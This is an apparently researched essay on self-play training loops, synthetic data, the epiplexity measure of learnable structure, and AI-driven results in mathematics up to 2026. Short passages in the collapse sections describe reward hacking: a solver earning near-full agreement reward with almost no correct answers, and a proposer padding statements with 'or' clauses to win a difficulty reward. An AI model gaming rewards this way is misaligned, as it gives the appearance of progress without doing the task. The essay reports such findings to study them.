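| Qwen3, 8 billion | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker, 3 billion | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
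| OctoThinker, 8 billion | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

SPICE improved steadily over 640 training steps. Its results also depended on the subject of the documents. With only mathematical documents, the smaller Qwen model averaged 53.4 per cent on mathematics and 29.8 per cent on general reasoning. With only general documents, it averaged 44.4 and 37.0 per cent. This difference would be expected if the documents supply information, but practice on similar questions could have the same effect.

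The comparison needs to be repeated independently, because the larger OctoThinker model's score with SPICE exactly equals the best competing score on seven of the 11 tests, which would be a surprising coincidence. Part of SPICE's advantage also comes from its reward rule rather than its documents. Its challenger gets the highest reward when half of the solver's attempts succeed, and the smaller Qwen model's average fell from 44.9 to 40.7 per cent when Liu and colleagues substituted Absolute Zero's reward. In a separate test, removing the documents lowered the score by about three points. Since people wrote those documents, SPICE is still subject to the limit that worries Silver and Sutton.

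### Why the loops stall

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) investigated the causes of collapse by training a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters to predict the output of programs it had written itself. They based the solver's reward either on the true output or on agreement among 16 answers. They also trained with and without a filter that admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice. To rule out quirks of Python as an explanation for the results, they repeated the experiment in a tiny invented language where every valid program has exactly one output.

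| Solver's reward | Filter | Accuracy in Python (14% before) | Accuracy in the invented language (53% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True output | On | 71% | 61% |
| Agreement | On | 67% | 60–63% |
| True output | Off | below 1% | 50–58% |
| Agreement | Off | below 1% | 18–38% |

Without the filter, the agreement reward led the solver to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was right. Within about 200 steps in Python, the solver was earning nearly full reward with almost no correct answers. The true-output reward also failed in Python, because the proposer filled the training set with programs whose output varied from run to run, so the "true" output was partly random.

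Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the reward. That was clearly true in Python, but the results in the invented language support a narrower claim. A model rewarded for true outputs in that language stayed near its starting level without any filter, so a reliable reward can prevent collapse when every task has a definite answer. The agreement reward succeeded with the filter on. Since it can only strengthen answers that a model already tends to give, the base model could probably work out most of the outputs, but unreliably.

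When the filter let through 5 per cent of the bad programs, the solver's test score barely moved, but the damage showed in training, where the gap between its agreement and its accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44. As the share let through rose from 20 to 40 per cent, the test score fell from 65 per cent to almost zero.

Even the stable runs stopped improving. With the true-output reward, the model learned quickly for 160 steps, then more slowly from stored tasks, and stagnated after about 440. In the run with agreement rewards and a strict filter, eventually fewer than 1 per cent of new proposals were good enough to use. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside tasks, which would restore some of the human contribution.

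A proposer can also keep producing valid tasks that do little to improve the solver. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) asked a seven-billion-parameter model to prove 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. For each unsolved statement, a second copy of the model wrote a related but easier one for practice. When the second copy was rewarded only for difficulty, it learned to write long conclusions made of clauses joined by "or". More than 80 per cent of its statements eventually took this form, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of the originals. The solver could prove many of them, but this practice helped it little with the original statements.

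Bailey and colleagues added a third copy of the model, the Guide, to score each practice problem for relevance and clarity. They estimate that with unlimited training the system would solve 67.1 per cent of the original statements, compared with 65.5 per cent without the Guide. Ordinary reinforcement learning would solve about seven points less than the full system. The Guide's gain of 1.6 points is small, as they treat differences below 1.1 points cautiously. Practice problems written without reference to an unsolved statement gave no benefit.

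After about 200 rounds, the model had solved more of the statements than a related model with 671 billion parameters. But the larger model had only four attempts at each statement. The smaller one made 6.3 million attempts in total, including those at practice problems, or about 1,900 per statement. The result shows that a long search with good practice problems can make up for a model's smaller size, but it doesn't show that the smaller model had become better at mathematics.

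The solver can also cause training to stall. Under one common training method, its answers lost nearly all their variety, so it solved each problem either every time or never. The model that wrote the problems then received no reward for any of them, so it stopped learning.

Tasks without a definite answer are even harder. *G-Zero* (2026) trains models on open-ended writing, and its third training round on a Llama model collapsed. The answers had become so short that a quality filter rejected all 1,994 candidate pairs. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, reports that long conversations between copies of a model tend to settle into the same few patterns whatever the topic.

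### Novel and learnable

Researchers call a system open-ended if it can keep producing new things indefinitely. In 2024 Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind made this precise by bringing in an observer who watches the system's outputs and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t,T) be the observer's expected error in predicting output T after seeing the first t outputs. The outputs are novel if, for any fixed t, the error keeps reaching higher values as T increases. They are learnable if seeing more of the history always helps, so that

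ℓ(t′,T) < ℓ(t,T) whenever t < t′ < T.

A system is open-ended for an observer if the observer can't fully predict its outputs but gets better at predicting them by seeing more. A program that counts upwards fails because the observer soon predicts every number, and one that prints coin flips fails because watching it longer never improves the observer's predictions. The definition excludes the trivial kind of creation that defeated Holloway's entropy argument.

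POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues at Uber presented in 2019, was an earlier attempt to build such a system. It evolved obstacle courses together with simulated two-legged walkers, starting from flat ground. POET made new courses by changing the gaps, stumps and roughness of old ones, and kept a course only if it was neither too easy nor too hard for the existing walkers. It trained the walkers with evolution strategies and regularly tried them on one another's courses. One walker had learned to cross flat ground with a knee dragging. Its descendant had to stand up to get over stumps, and it beat the original when POET moved it back to flat ground. POET also produced walkers for courses that were too hard to learn by direct training.

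POET stopped producing new kinds of courses because each course was defined by only a few numbers, which limited the variety. In 2020 the same group gave it a richer way to describe terrain, and it kept producing new solvable courses for longer.

No finite experiment can prove that a system is open-ended, because the definition covers all future outputs, but a plateau is evidence against it. R-Zero's decline and the stagnation that Pu and colleagues measured are also evidence against it. Absolute Zero's published runs are too short to settle the question. Bailey and colleagues' system kept learning for longer, but towards a fixed list of statements. To be open-ended, SPICE would need a continuing supply of new documents, and much of its novelty would then come from whoever wrote them.

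*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) treats theorems as points in a network, with links between related ones. Chen and Li prove that if the network is well connected, a system that finds new theorems by wandering along the links can increase its stock of proved theorems exponentially. But these theorems might not be novel in Hughes's sense, because they could all be variations on a few facts. Chen and Li therefore also propose a measure of diversity and a method meant to increase it.

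### Where training tasks come from

Commercial developers want their models to practise office work, software development and research as well as puzzles. Each kind of work needs an environment with a starting situation, tools the model can use and a program that scores the result. To teach a model to handle refunds, for example, a programmer might build a copy of an online shop and a check that the right customer got the right amount. Building an environment takes skilled labour, because a careless check would reward the wrong behaviour. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year.

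Programs can turn existing material into tasks with less effort. SWE-smith, which researchers at Stanford and Princeton released in 2025, introduces bugs into working software and keeps those that make an existing test fail. It produced 50,000 repair tasks from 128 software projects. The tasks were new, but people had written the software and the tests.

Models now build whole environments too. For V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek had an agent fill a database, write tools for using it, and create a task with a solution and a checking program. One task was to plan a trip within a budget and several other restrictions, which is hard to do but easy to check. DeepSeek kept only the tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments.

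The 2026 successors of Absolute Zero mostly extend the loop to other sources of feedback. In *MM-Zero*, one copy of a model describes a picture, another writes code that draws it, and a third answers questions about it. *LongZero* applies the loop to reasoning over long texts. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* uses software that computes the best solution to planning problems. It reports that a model with eight billion parameters outperformed a general-purpose one with 744 billion. Adding a small set of human-written problems improved the smaller model further, so its own problems had not covered everything useful in the human ones.

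These loops draw on code and calculation, so they add derived structure. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents without human-written questions to use a search engine, and reports that they match or beat agents trained on such questions. A search can return facts the model never learned, but only facts somebody has already recorded.

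## Measuring the learnable structure in data, 2026

When a model practises on programs it has written, the programs determine the outputs, so the outputs add zero bits by Shannon's measure. Yet Absolute Zero's models improved by learning from such outputs. In January 2026 Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure that can account for this. Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", measures how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from a dataset.

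### Splitting a dataset into structure and noise

To send a dataset in as few bits as possible, someone can first send a program that gives a probability to every dataset that might occur, then send the actual data in a code based on those probabilities. Data with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits in this code. A longer program adds bits, but it can shorten the total message by predicting the data better. Statisticians have long chosen between models by looking for the one that gives the shortest total message.

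Finzi and colleagues add a time limit, so that only programs that finish within T steps are allowed. Let P* be the program that gives the shortest total for a dataset X, and |P*| its length in bits. Then

S = |P*| and H = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)],

where E is the average over the datasets that the source might produce. S is the epiplexity. H is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that this program can't predict.

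A million coin flips have an H of a million bits and almost no S, because no program predicts them better than a one-line program that treats all strings as equally likely. A million alternating zeros and ones have almost no H or S. English text has a lot of both, because a good predictor has to contain a lot of grammar and facts, and the next word is still often hard to predict.

The time limit matters most for data that only look random, such as the output of a secure pseudorandom generator. With unlimited time, a short program could try every possible seed, so H would be about the length of the seed. Within a realistic time limit, no program can predict the output better than by guessing, so H is about the length of the whole output.

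By this measure, a deterministic computation can create information, as Finzi and colleagues prove for generators of this kind. But their proof concerns H, so the information created is apparent noise. Their theorem about structure is much weaker. It shows that if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as cryptographers believe, then there are datasets whose epiplexity grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of their size. For a billion bits, that logarithm is only about 30, and the proof doesn't identify any such dataset. The claim that computation can create large amounts of structure therefore rests on experiments.

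### Estimating epiplexity from a training run

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so the experimenters use neural networks as the programs. Counting the bits in a network's parameters would usually greatly overestimate how much it has learned, since a large network trained on a little data has learned very little. The experimenters instead estimate this amount from how the network's training went.

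The simple estimate of epiplexity is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. Suppose a network's loss averages 5 bits per token over the first million tokens, then 4, 3.5 and 3.2 over the second, third and fourth million, and then settles at 3. The estimated epiplexity is the total excess over the final loss, or 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 3.7 million bits. The area is small for pure noise, because the loss never falls, and for a trivial pattern, because the loss falls almost at once. It is large when the network keeps improving for a long time.

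This estimate is based on a way a sender could transmit the training data piece by piece, coding each piece with the current network and then training the network on it. A receiver who trains an identical network in step would end up with both the data and the final network. Subtracting the bits needed to code the data with the final network from the total bits sent leaves the bits needed to describe the network. But both figures are only upper limits on the shortest possible descriptions, so their difference need not be an upper limit on anything. The implied program also might not run within the time limit.

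For the more rigorous estimate, a teacher network trains on the real data and a student trains on samples from the teacher. To let a receiver reproduce each sample, a sender transmits roughly the number of bits by which the student's predictions fall short of the teacher's. Adding up these bits gives the length of an actual program for rebuilding the student, with a known running time. This method takes 2 to 10 times as long as ordinary training. It also covers only the network types and training settings that the experimenters try, so a better program could exist.

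The simple estimate was usually several times larger than the rigorous one. The two mostly ranked datasets in the same order, although this is not guaranteed. Epiplexity figures are therefore more reliable for comparing datasets than for measuring how much learnable structure each one contains.

### Three rules for a row of cells

Finzi and colleagues tested the measure on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a rule determines each cell's new value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

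The experimenters gave networks a row of 64 cells and trained them to predict the same row 48 steps later. Under every rule, the starting row determines the later row, so the later row has zero Shannon entropy given the starting row. In the table, L, C and R are the values of the left neighbour, the cell and the right neighbour, and "xor" gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

| Rule | New value of the cell | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
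|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | not L | Low | Low |
| 30 | L xor (C or R) | Near the maximum | Almost none |
| 54 | C xor (L or R) | Medium | High |

Rule 15 sets each cell to the opposite of its left neighbour. Over 48 steps the reversals cancel out, so the final row is the starting row shifted by 48 places. The networks learned this quickly. They made no progress with rule 30. With rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly. This rule produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways, and a network can learn to recognise them without computing every cell.

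The formulas for rules 30 and 54 are the same except that L and C are swapped. The two programs have the same length and take the same time to run, but rule 30 produced noise and rule 54 produced structure. Neither the amount of computing used to make synthetic data nor the complexity of its source is a good guide to how much a model can learn from it.

The result for rule 30 also depends on how much work the prediction takes. In another experiment with only eight steps of rule 30, a network learned to predict the outcome perfectly, but it couldn't fully work out the starting row from the outcome, which is harder.

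### Learning more than the program contained

Finzi and colleagues argue that a model trained to predict data may have to learn more than was needed to produce them, because producing data can be much easier than predicting them. This challenges the common view that a model trained to imitate a source can at best reproduce that source. The author of a detective story, for example, can choose the murderer first, while a model predicting the name may have to work it out from the clues.

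One experiment used a table of how likely each of eight symbols was to follow each other one. A program drew a random table, generated a sequence of 512 symbols from it, deleted part of the table, and then showed the network the sequence and the rest of the table. The network could look up the remaining probabilities but had to estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far, which the generating program never had to do. Epiplexity was highest when part of the table was missing, because the network then needed both skills, instead of only lookup with a complete table or only estimation with no table.

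In a harder version, the experimenters hid a few cells of the starting row and had the networks predict the result of four steps of rule 30. The networks eventually reached the best possible predictions, but the computing they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. This fits the networks trying every combination of hidden values and dropping those that the visible output contradicts. Epiplexity also rose with each hidden cell.

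A model can therefore contain procedures that were absent from the program that generated its data. Finzi and colleagues think there is probably no fixed limit on how much larger the best predictor can be than the program, but they haven't proved it. The structure the networks learned here was derived, since all of it followed from the probabilities and rules.

More computing can also reduce the measured structure. Some networks wrote out the row every four steps on the way to the 64th step of rule 54, while others predicted the 64th row directly. With more computing, the direct predictors improved by learning more about travelling patterns, and epiplexity rose. Above a certain amount of computing, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and epiplexity dropped sharply. They had probably learned the rule itself, which is very short, and had enough computing to apply it repeatedly.

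The same reasoning applies to AlphaZero. With enough time, a short program could play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation, so an observer with unlimited computing power would have very little to learn beyond the rules. AlphaZero could not search that far, and its networks have tens of millions of parameters. On this account, the information in those networks came from the computation spent on self-play, and it is valuable because nobody has enough computing power to run the short program.

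### Text, chess and images

Finzi and colleagues also used the measure to compare natural sources of data. They took five billion tokens each of web text, recorded chess games and small greyscale images, and gave each the same computing budget, with networks of up to 160 million parameters. By the rigorous estimate, text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. Over 99 per cent of the information in the images was random, mostly the exact brightness of individual pixels. Even in text, structure was a tiny fraction of the information.

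This supports those who answered LeCun that the number of raw bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. But it doesn't test his argument directly, because a set of small still images poorly represents four years of visual experience. The datasets were also equal in size only by number of tokens, and a token was one character in the text and chess data but one pixel in the images.

For larger datasets, Finzi and colleagues used published scaling laws. In the Chinchilla law, the part of the loss that depends on the amount of training text is B/D^β. The area under this curve above its final value is

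S ≈ (β/(1 − β)) · B · D^(1−β),

which is the simple estimate of epiplexity for D tokens when computing is plentiful. The table shows what the formula gives for a trillion tokens with the constants they used, converted to bits.

| Data | Estimated epiplexity |
|---|---|
| Text | 90 billion bits |
| Images, compressed into patches | 14 billion bits |
| Video, compressed into patches | 7.5 billion bits |
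| Images, pixel by pixel | 1 to 5 billion bits |

The ranking matches their own estimates at 10²⁵ operations. Compressing images into patches before training raises the figure, probably because it removes fine detail that no network could predict. Video has a lower figure than images of the same resolution, probably because successive frames are so similar.

The figure for text uses Hoffmann's original constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected. The corrected constants give 71 billion bits, or about 9 gigabytes, so text stays well ahead. That is 0.07 bits of structure per token, far below the 3 bits that Ord assumed a model learns from each token. The simple estimate also tends to be too high.

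Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task, because it measures the amount of structure in data regardless of what the structure is about. For example, they trained networks on records of the same chess games, with the final position listed either after the moves or before them. Predicting the moves from the final position is harder, and this order gave both more time-bounded entropy and more epiplexity. After further training, the networks that had seen the position first were clearly better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at chess puzzles.

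There is also some evidence from language models. In 2025, Yiding Jiang and colleagues introduced ADO, a method that shifts training towards the parts of a text collection on which the loss is falling fastest. Models trained with ADO did better on a set of seven tests than models trained with ordinary sampling, and Finzi and colleagues calculate that the text ADO selected also had higher epiplexity. This one comparison can't establish that the extra structure caused the better scores.

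### Automata before text

If structure is what makes data useful, a model might learn some of what it needs from data unrelated to language. In 2024 Shiyang Zhang and colleagues trained separate models on different elementary automata and tested them on other tasks. According to Finzi and colleagues, models trained on complex rules in the same class as rule 54 tended to do best. That agrees with the epiplexity measurements, but the experiment compared automata only with one another, so it can't show whether data from them could replace text.

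In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) asked whether training on cellular automata could prepare a model for text. They used a grid of 12 by 12 cells with ten possible values each. Each training sequence had its own rule for updating the cells, given by a new neural network with random parameters. The researchers kept only sequences that a standard file compressor could not shrink below half their size, which removed the most repetitive ones. To predict the later grids in a sequence, a model had to infer the rule from the earlier ones. The rule is again a hidden cause, and predicting text often requires inferring something similar.

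The models first trained on 164 million tokens of these grids and then on ordinary text, code or mathematics. This extra stage, called pre-pretraining, lowered perplexity by about 4 to 6 per cent in most comparisons, and models reached the loss of an ordinary run up to 1.6 times as fast. A 6 per cent reduction in perplexity saves about 0.09 bits per token. The effect on reasoning tests was mixed. On GSM8K, the share of problems solved within 32 attempts rose from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent. On BIG-bench Lite, a collection of varied tasks, the score within four attempts rose from 25.9 to 36.5 per cent. A gain on a programming test was too small to distinguish from chance.

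Training on 164 million tokens of automata prepared the models better than training on 1.6 billion tokens of extra web text. Lee and colleagues suggest that text is useful for pretraining mainly because of its structure, not its meaning. They hope eventually to do nearly all pretraining on synthetic data and use a small amount of text to teach meaning. Their experiments fall far short of that, since their largest model was trained on 98 billion tokens of text after the automata, about 600 times the number of automata tokens.

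*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, October 2026) gives good reason to doubt even the smaller claim. The researchers repeated the experiment with the original settings and got a similar gain of 5.4 per cent. When they started the numbers that represent each token at much smaller random values, both kinds of model improved, but the ones without automata improved more, and the gap closed. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore have come from compensating for poor starting values.

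They also tested whether such data are worth their computing cost. If a developer has a fixed budget, every operation spent on automata is one not spent on text. Stern and colleagues gave up to 10 per cent of the budget to one of several alternatives:

- neural cellular automata;
- strings of correctly nested brackets, for which earlier researchers had reported about 2 per cent lower perplexity;
- an invented language in which a model has to look up the values of names defined earlier;
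- computer code, in the experiments where text was plentiful.

None of these lowered the loss on new text as much as using the whole budget for ordinary text. This held for a model with 881 million parameters trained on 50 billion tokens. In another experiment, only 100 million tokens of text were available, and training on them repeatedly still worked better than any of the synthetic data.

That last test was less severe than it sounds, because at about six operations per parameter for each token, the budget allowed roughly three passes over the text. Chai and Xiong found that text loses little of its value in a second pass, and synthetic data might do better against a tenth or twentieth. Stern and colleagues found a benefit when they added synthetic training to the text budget instead of taking it out of that budget. Training first on automata and brackets helped models that then trained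 on 50 or 100 million tokens of text, even with the better starting values, but the advantage was gone by a billion tokens.

The models also forgot most of what they had learned from the synthetic data once they moved on to text. Mixing the synthetic data in throughout training prevented this but didn't significantly improve their predictions of text. So the structure they had learned from automata was mostly no use for text even when they retained it, which is consistent with the caveat about epiplexity.

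The comparison with extra web text may also have put the web text at a disadvantage. Lee and colleagues trained on the extra text as a separate stage, then reset the training program's running records of how to adjust each parameter before the next stage. Stern and colleagues found that such a reset made the final loss worse for models that went from text to more text. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment on the three-billion-parameter model with the better starting values, so a benefit at that size remains possible.

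### Simulators, programmed and learned

Unlike automata, whose rules are arbitrary, a simulator of a real system follows rules that people worked out from observation. Its output can therefore teach a model about the world, up to the limit of what its programmers knew. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026), in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, explain why particle physicists need simulation. A theory predicts what happens when two protons collide, but the resulting particles break up and scatter at random in many stages before reaching a detector. No formula gives the probability of what the detector will record, so physicists simulate the whole chain many times. They also use the simulated collisions as labelled examples to train other programs.

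A detailed simulation of one collision takes 1 to 10 seconds, and an analysis may need one to ten billion of them. Even the low end of both ranges would occupy a single processor for about 32 years. Physicists therefore train generative models on the simulator's output, which produce new samples 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast. These models add no physics that the simulator lacked, and they can lose some, because their samples may look right individually but still get the relations between measurements wrong. Grosso and colleagues warn that errors in either kind of simulator can carry through the analysis and lead to a false discovery.

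Developers also train simulators on recordings of the world or of games. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in 2025, generates a scene from a written description and lets a user or a program move around in it for a few minutes. Dreamer 4, from the same year, learned a model of the video game Minecraft from recordings of people playing, and an agent then practised inside that model. The agent learned to find diamonds, a task with many steps, without practising in the real game, although it rarely succeeded. The recordings supplied the facts about the game, and the agent learned through practice how to act on them. In situations the recordings don't cover, such a simulator's predictions are only guesses, and an agent may learn to exploit the wrong ones. These systems teach agents to act in a setting, but neither replaces text as the source of a language model's general knowledge.

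*Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to markets, argues that a model can learn from simulated prices in a financial crisis because it has to discover the regularities for itself, but that the epiplexity of those prices can collapse if the model is given the simulator's code. By the definition, that happens only if the model has time to run the code. A network that is given the formula for rule 54 but doesn't have time to compute 48 steps of it can still benefit from learning the travelling patterns.

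### The limit set by complete inputs

None of this breaks the data processing inequality, because epiplexity isn't information about anything in particular. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, by Hector Zenil and colleagues, makes the relation between the two explicit. According to the paper, no procedure can output more information about an unknown mechanism than its complete inputs contain, counting all background knowledge as well as the observations. But a procedure with limited time may extract only part of that information, and a better search method or representation of the data can let it extract more. The paper defines an "accessible" amount of information for a given computing budget. This amount can grow with more computing while the total stays fixed.

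This is compatible with what Finzi's group found. Epiplexity measures structure of any kind in a dataset, while accessible information measures only the part relevant to a chosen task. The automata experiments suggest that accessible information is closer to what a developer needs to know, but measuring it requires choosing a task in advance.

Zenil and colleagues also measured how well language models find patterns in unfamiliar data. They gave 26 model versions, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, sequences of digits produced by tiny programs. They compared the models with a simple rule that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far. A predictor that mixes several methods and gives this rule one tenth of the weight can never fall more than log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits behind it. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the rule, the median was 36.5 and the worst was 128.

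These are poor results, but some of the loss came from probability the models gave to tokens that weren't digits in the sequence. Over 256 digits, the three best models' gap behind the simple rule settled at 7 to 13 bits, so they eventually kept pace with it, while others fell further behind. The test is good evidence that training on text does not produce an ideal pattern finder, but it has little bearing on what a model can discover when it can write and check programs.

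The paper's case against rapid self-improvement is instead that training a model to match its own output does not drive improvement, because a perfect match would leave the model unchanged. To improve, a system needs a test that can prove it wrong. Zenil and colleagues want it to build explicit programs, equations or causal models and check them against evidence or formal rules. They accept that a neural network could do this and say that leading developers have already moved in this direction. Their argument therefore applies mainly to systems that only predict text.

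The evidence from outside can also make up a shrinking share of the training data without losing its effect. In a simplified model, each round mixes the current model's distribution with the true one, which removes a fraction of the remaining error equal to the true distribution's share. If that share is 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, one hundredth of the original error remains after 99 rounds. If the share falls faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, at least half the error always remains. The calculation assumes that the outside evidence is exact, but real samples contain error.

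The evidence also does not have to come from people. Zenil and colleagues point out that a system can need little human labour and still receive information from the outside world.

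## New results from search and experiment, up to 2026

Since 2023, AI systems have produced programs, proofs and laboratory results that do not appear in any earlier text. Usually a model trained on human writing proposes candidates, and a scorer, proof checker or instrument tests them. Scorers and proof checkers help find structure that can be derived from existing information, while instruments can also add new information from the physical world.

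### Language models that edit programs

In December 2023 Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented FunSearch, which searches for computer programs. A person supplies a scorer and a simple starting program, and marks the part that may change. FunSearch then repeats a loop:

1. It draws two programs from a store of earlier attempts, favouring those with high scores.
2. It shows both to a language model, the worse one first, and asks for the next version in the series.
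3. It runs the new program and discards it if it crashes or takes too long.
4. It scores the programs that work and adds them to the store.

FunSearch stores its programs in several separate groups, so one early success can't take over the whole store. It periodically clears the worse half of the groups and restarts them with programs from the better half. The language model's parameters never change, so all the progress accumulates in the store.

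FunSearch's best-known result is about the 6,561 strings of eight digits in which every digit is 0, 1 or 2. Three strings form a line if, at each position, their digits are all equal or all different. A cap set is a collection that contains no line, and mathematicians want to know how large one can be. People had found a cap set of 496 strings, and FunSearch found one of 512. Nobody knows whether a larger one exists. A computer can check FunSearch's result in a fraction of a second, because any two strings determine the third on their line, so it only has to go through the 130,816 pairs.

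FunSearch wrote a short function that ranked all 6,561 strings, rather than writing out the 512 directly. A fixed program then went down the ranking and added each string unless it completed a line. People can read such functions, and in a related problem the researchers noticed a symmetry in one of them and used it to narrow later searches.

A language model needs fewer trials than random mutation because it has learned what working code looks like. Suppose an improvement requires 20 particular tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000. Each token takes 15 bits to specify, so random typing would produce the improvement about once in 2³⁰⁰ attempts. A model that gives each of those tokens a probability of one half would produce it about once in 2²⁰, or a million, attempts. FunSearch generated roughly that many programs in a run. In this example, 280 of the 300 bits come from human code and the other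 20 must come from the scorer.

Real genetic programming does better than random typing because it can swap whole pieces of valid code, so the true saving is smaller. But when Joel Lehman and colleagues at OpenAI tested programs with planted bugs in 2022, random mutation fell much further behind a language model as the number of bugs grew. Because a language model follows programmers' habits, it is less likely to make unusual changes, and a search that uses one may take longer to find the best program if that program looks strange to programmers.

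AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses stronger models and can edit whole programs of several hundred lines. One of its results is a method for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Multiplying two four-by-four matrices in the ordinary way takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs 49. AlphaEvolve's method needs 48 and also works when the numbers are complex. Larger matrices can be split into blocks and the method applied at every level, so the reduction compounds. For 1,024-by-1,024 matrices, the method needs (48/49)⁵ times as many multiplications as Strassen's, or about 10 per cent fewer.

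Others soon pointed out that a method from 1970 needs only 46 multiplications. It relies on a × b equalling b × a, which is true of numbers but not of blocks of a matrix, so it can't be applied level by level to larger matrices. AlphaEvolve's result was therefore new, but in a narrower sense than some headlines suggested. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about three quarters of the time and improved on it about a fifth of the time.

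### From competition problems to open ones

Most mathematical claims, unlike the existence of a cap set, can't be proved just by producing an example. DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. Its network first learned from code, mathematical text and human-written Lean proofs. There were too few formal problems to practise on, so another model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, many of them variants of the same problem. A bad translation did little harm, because it was still a definite statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove. AlphaProof searched for proofs one step at a time, Lean checked each step, and the successful proofs became training data.

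At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and DeepMind's geometry program solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get nine hours in total. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof wrote many variants of each one and trained on those before trying the original again.

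Olympiad problems have known solutions. It is harder to establish whether AI can solve problems that nobody has solved. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had only found existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, had listed the ten as open because he did not know of a solution.

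*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that Epoch AI designed to avoid this confusion. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still unsolved in August, looking for the most important and difficult. A model had one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove the statement in Lean. It had no internet access but could consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

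Of the five models Epoch AI tested, only GPT-6 Astra solved any of the 68 problems. It solved two, one with a counterexample for $218 and the other with a proof for $247. Epoch AI then tried the same model again with larger budgets and different settings.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
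| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra's attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. The successes look cheap on their own, because most of the money went on failures. Nobody could tell in advance which problems Astra would solve.

These five results are among the best evidence that a language model can add to mathematics. No proof of any of the 68 was known in August. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the latest training cutoff of any model it has evaluated at June 2026, so Astra could not have memorised a published solution. The checker accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the statement that Epoch AI supplied. An AI translated some of these statements into Lean, and Bloom reviewed the translations. The rest came from a library that Google DeepMind maintains.

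### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released far more results, all from a model it had not made public. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports 722 manuscripts on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other fields. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive public service.

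Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI considers 63 per cent of the 372 problems fully solved and claims special cases of another 27 per cent. They add that about 42 per cent come with a complete Lean proof, which would be roughly 156 problems. The other 216 or so rest at least partly on arguments in ordinary mathematical prose. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative told Retraction Watch that OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification.

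A Lean proof is strong evidence that a formal statement is true, but the statement may not mean what mathematicians intended. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if 3 and 5 are declared as natural numbers, which can't be negative. A formula copied from a paper could therefore become much easier to prove, or false. When Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the original problems.

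Some support came by 29 October, when people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems in Epoch AI's collection. Epoch AI credits many of these solutions to OpenAI's release and lists them as found outside its own test. They are a useful sample because Bloom chose the problems before OpenAI published its results, but they cover only a small part of the release.

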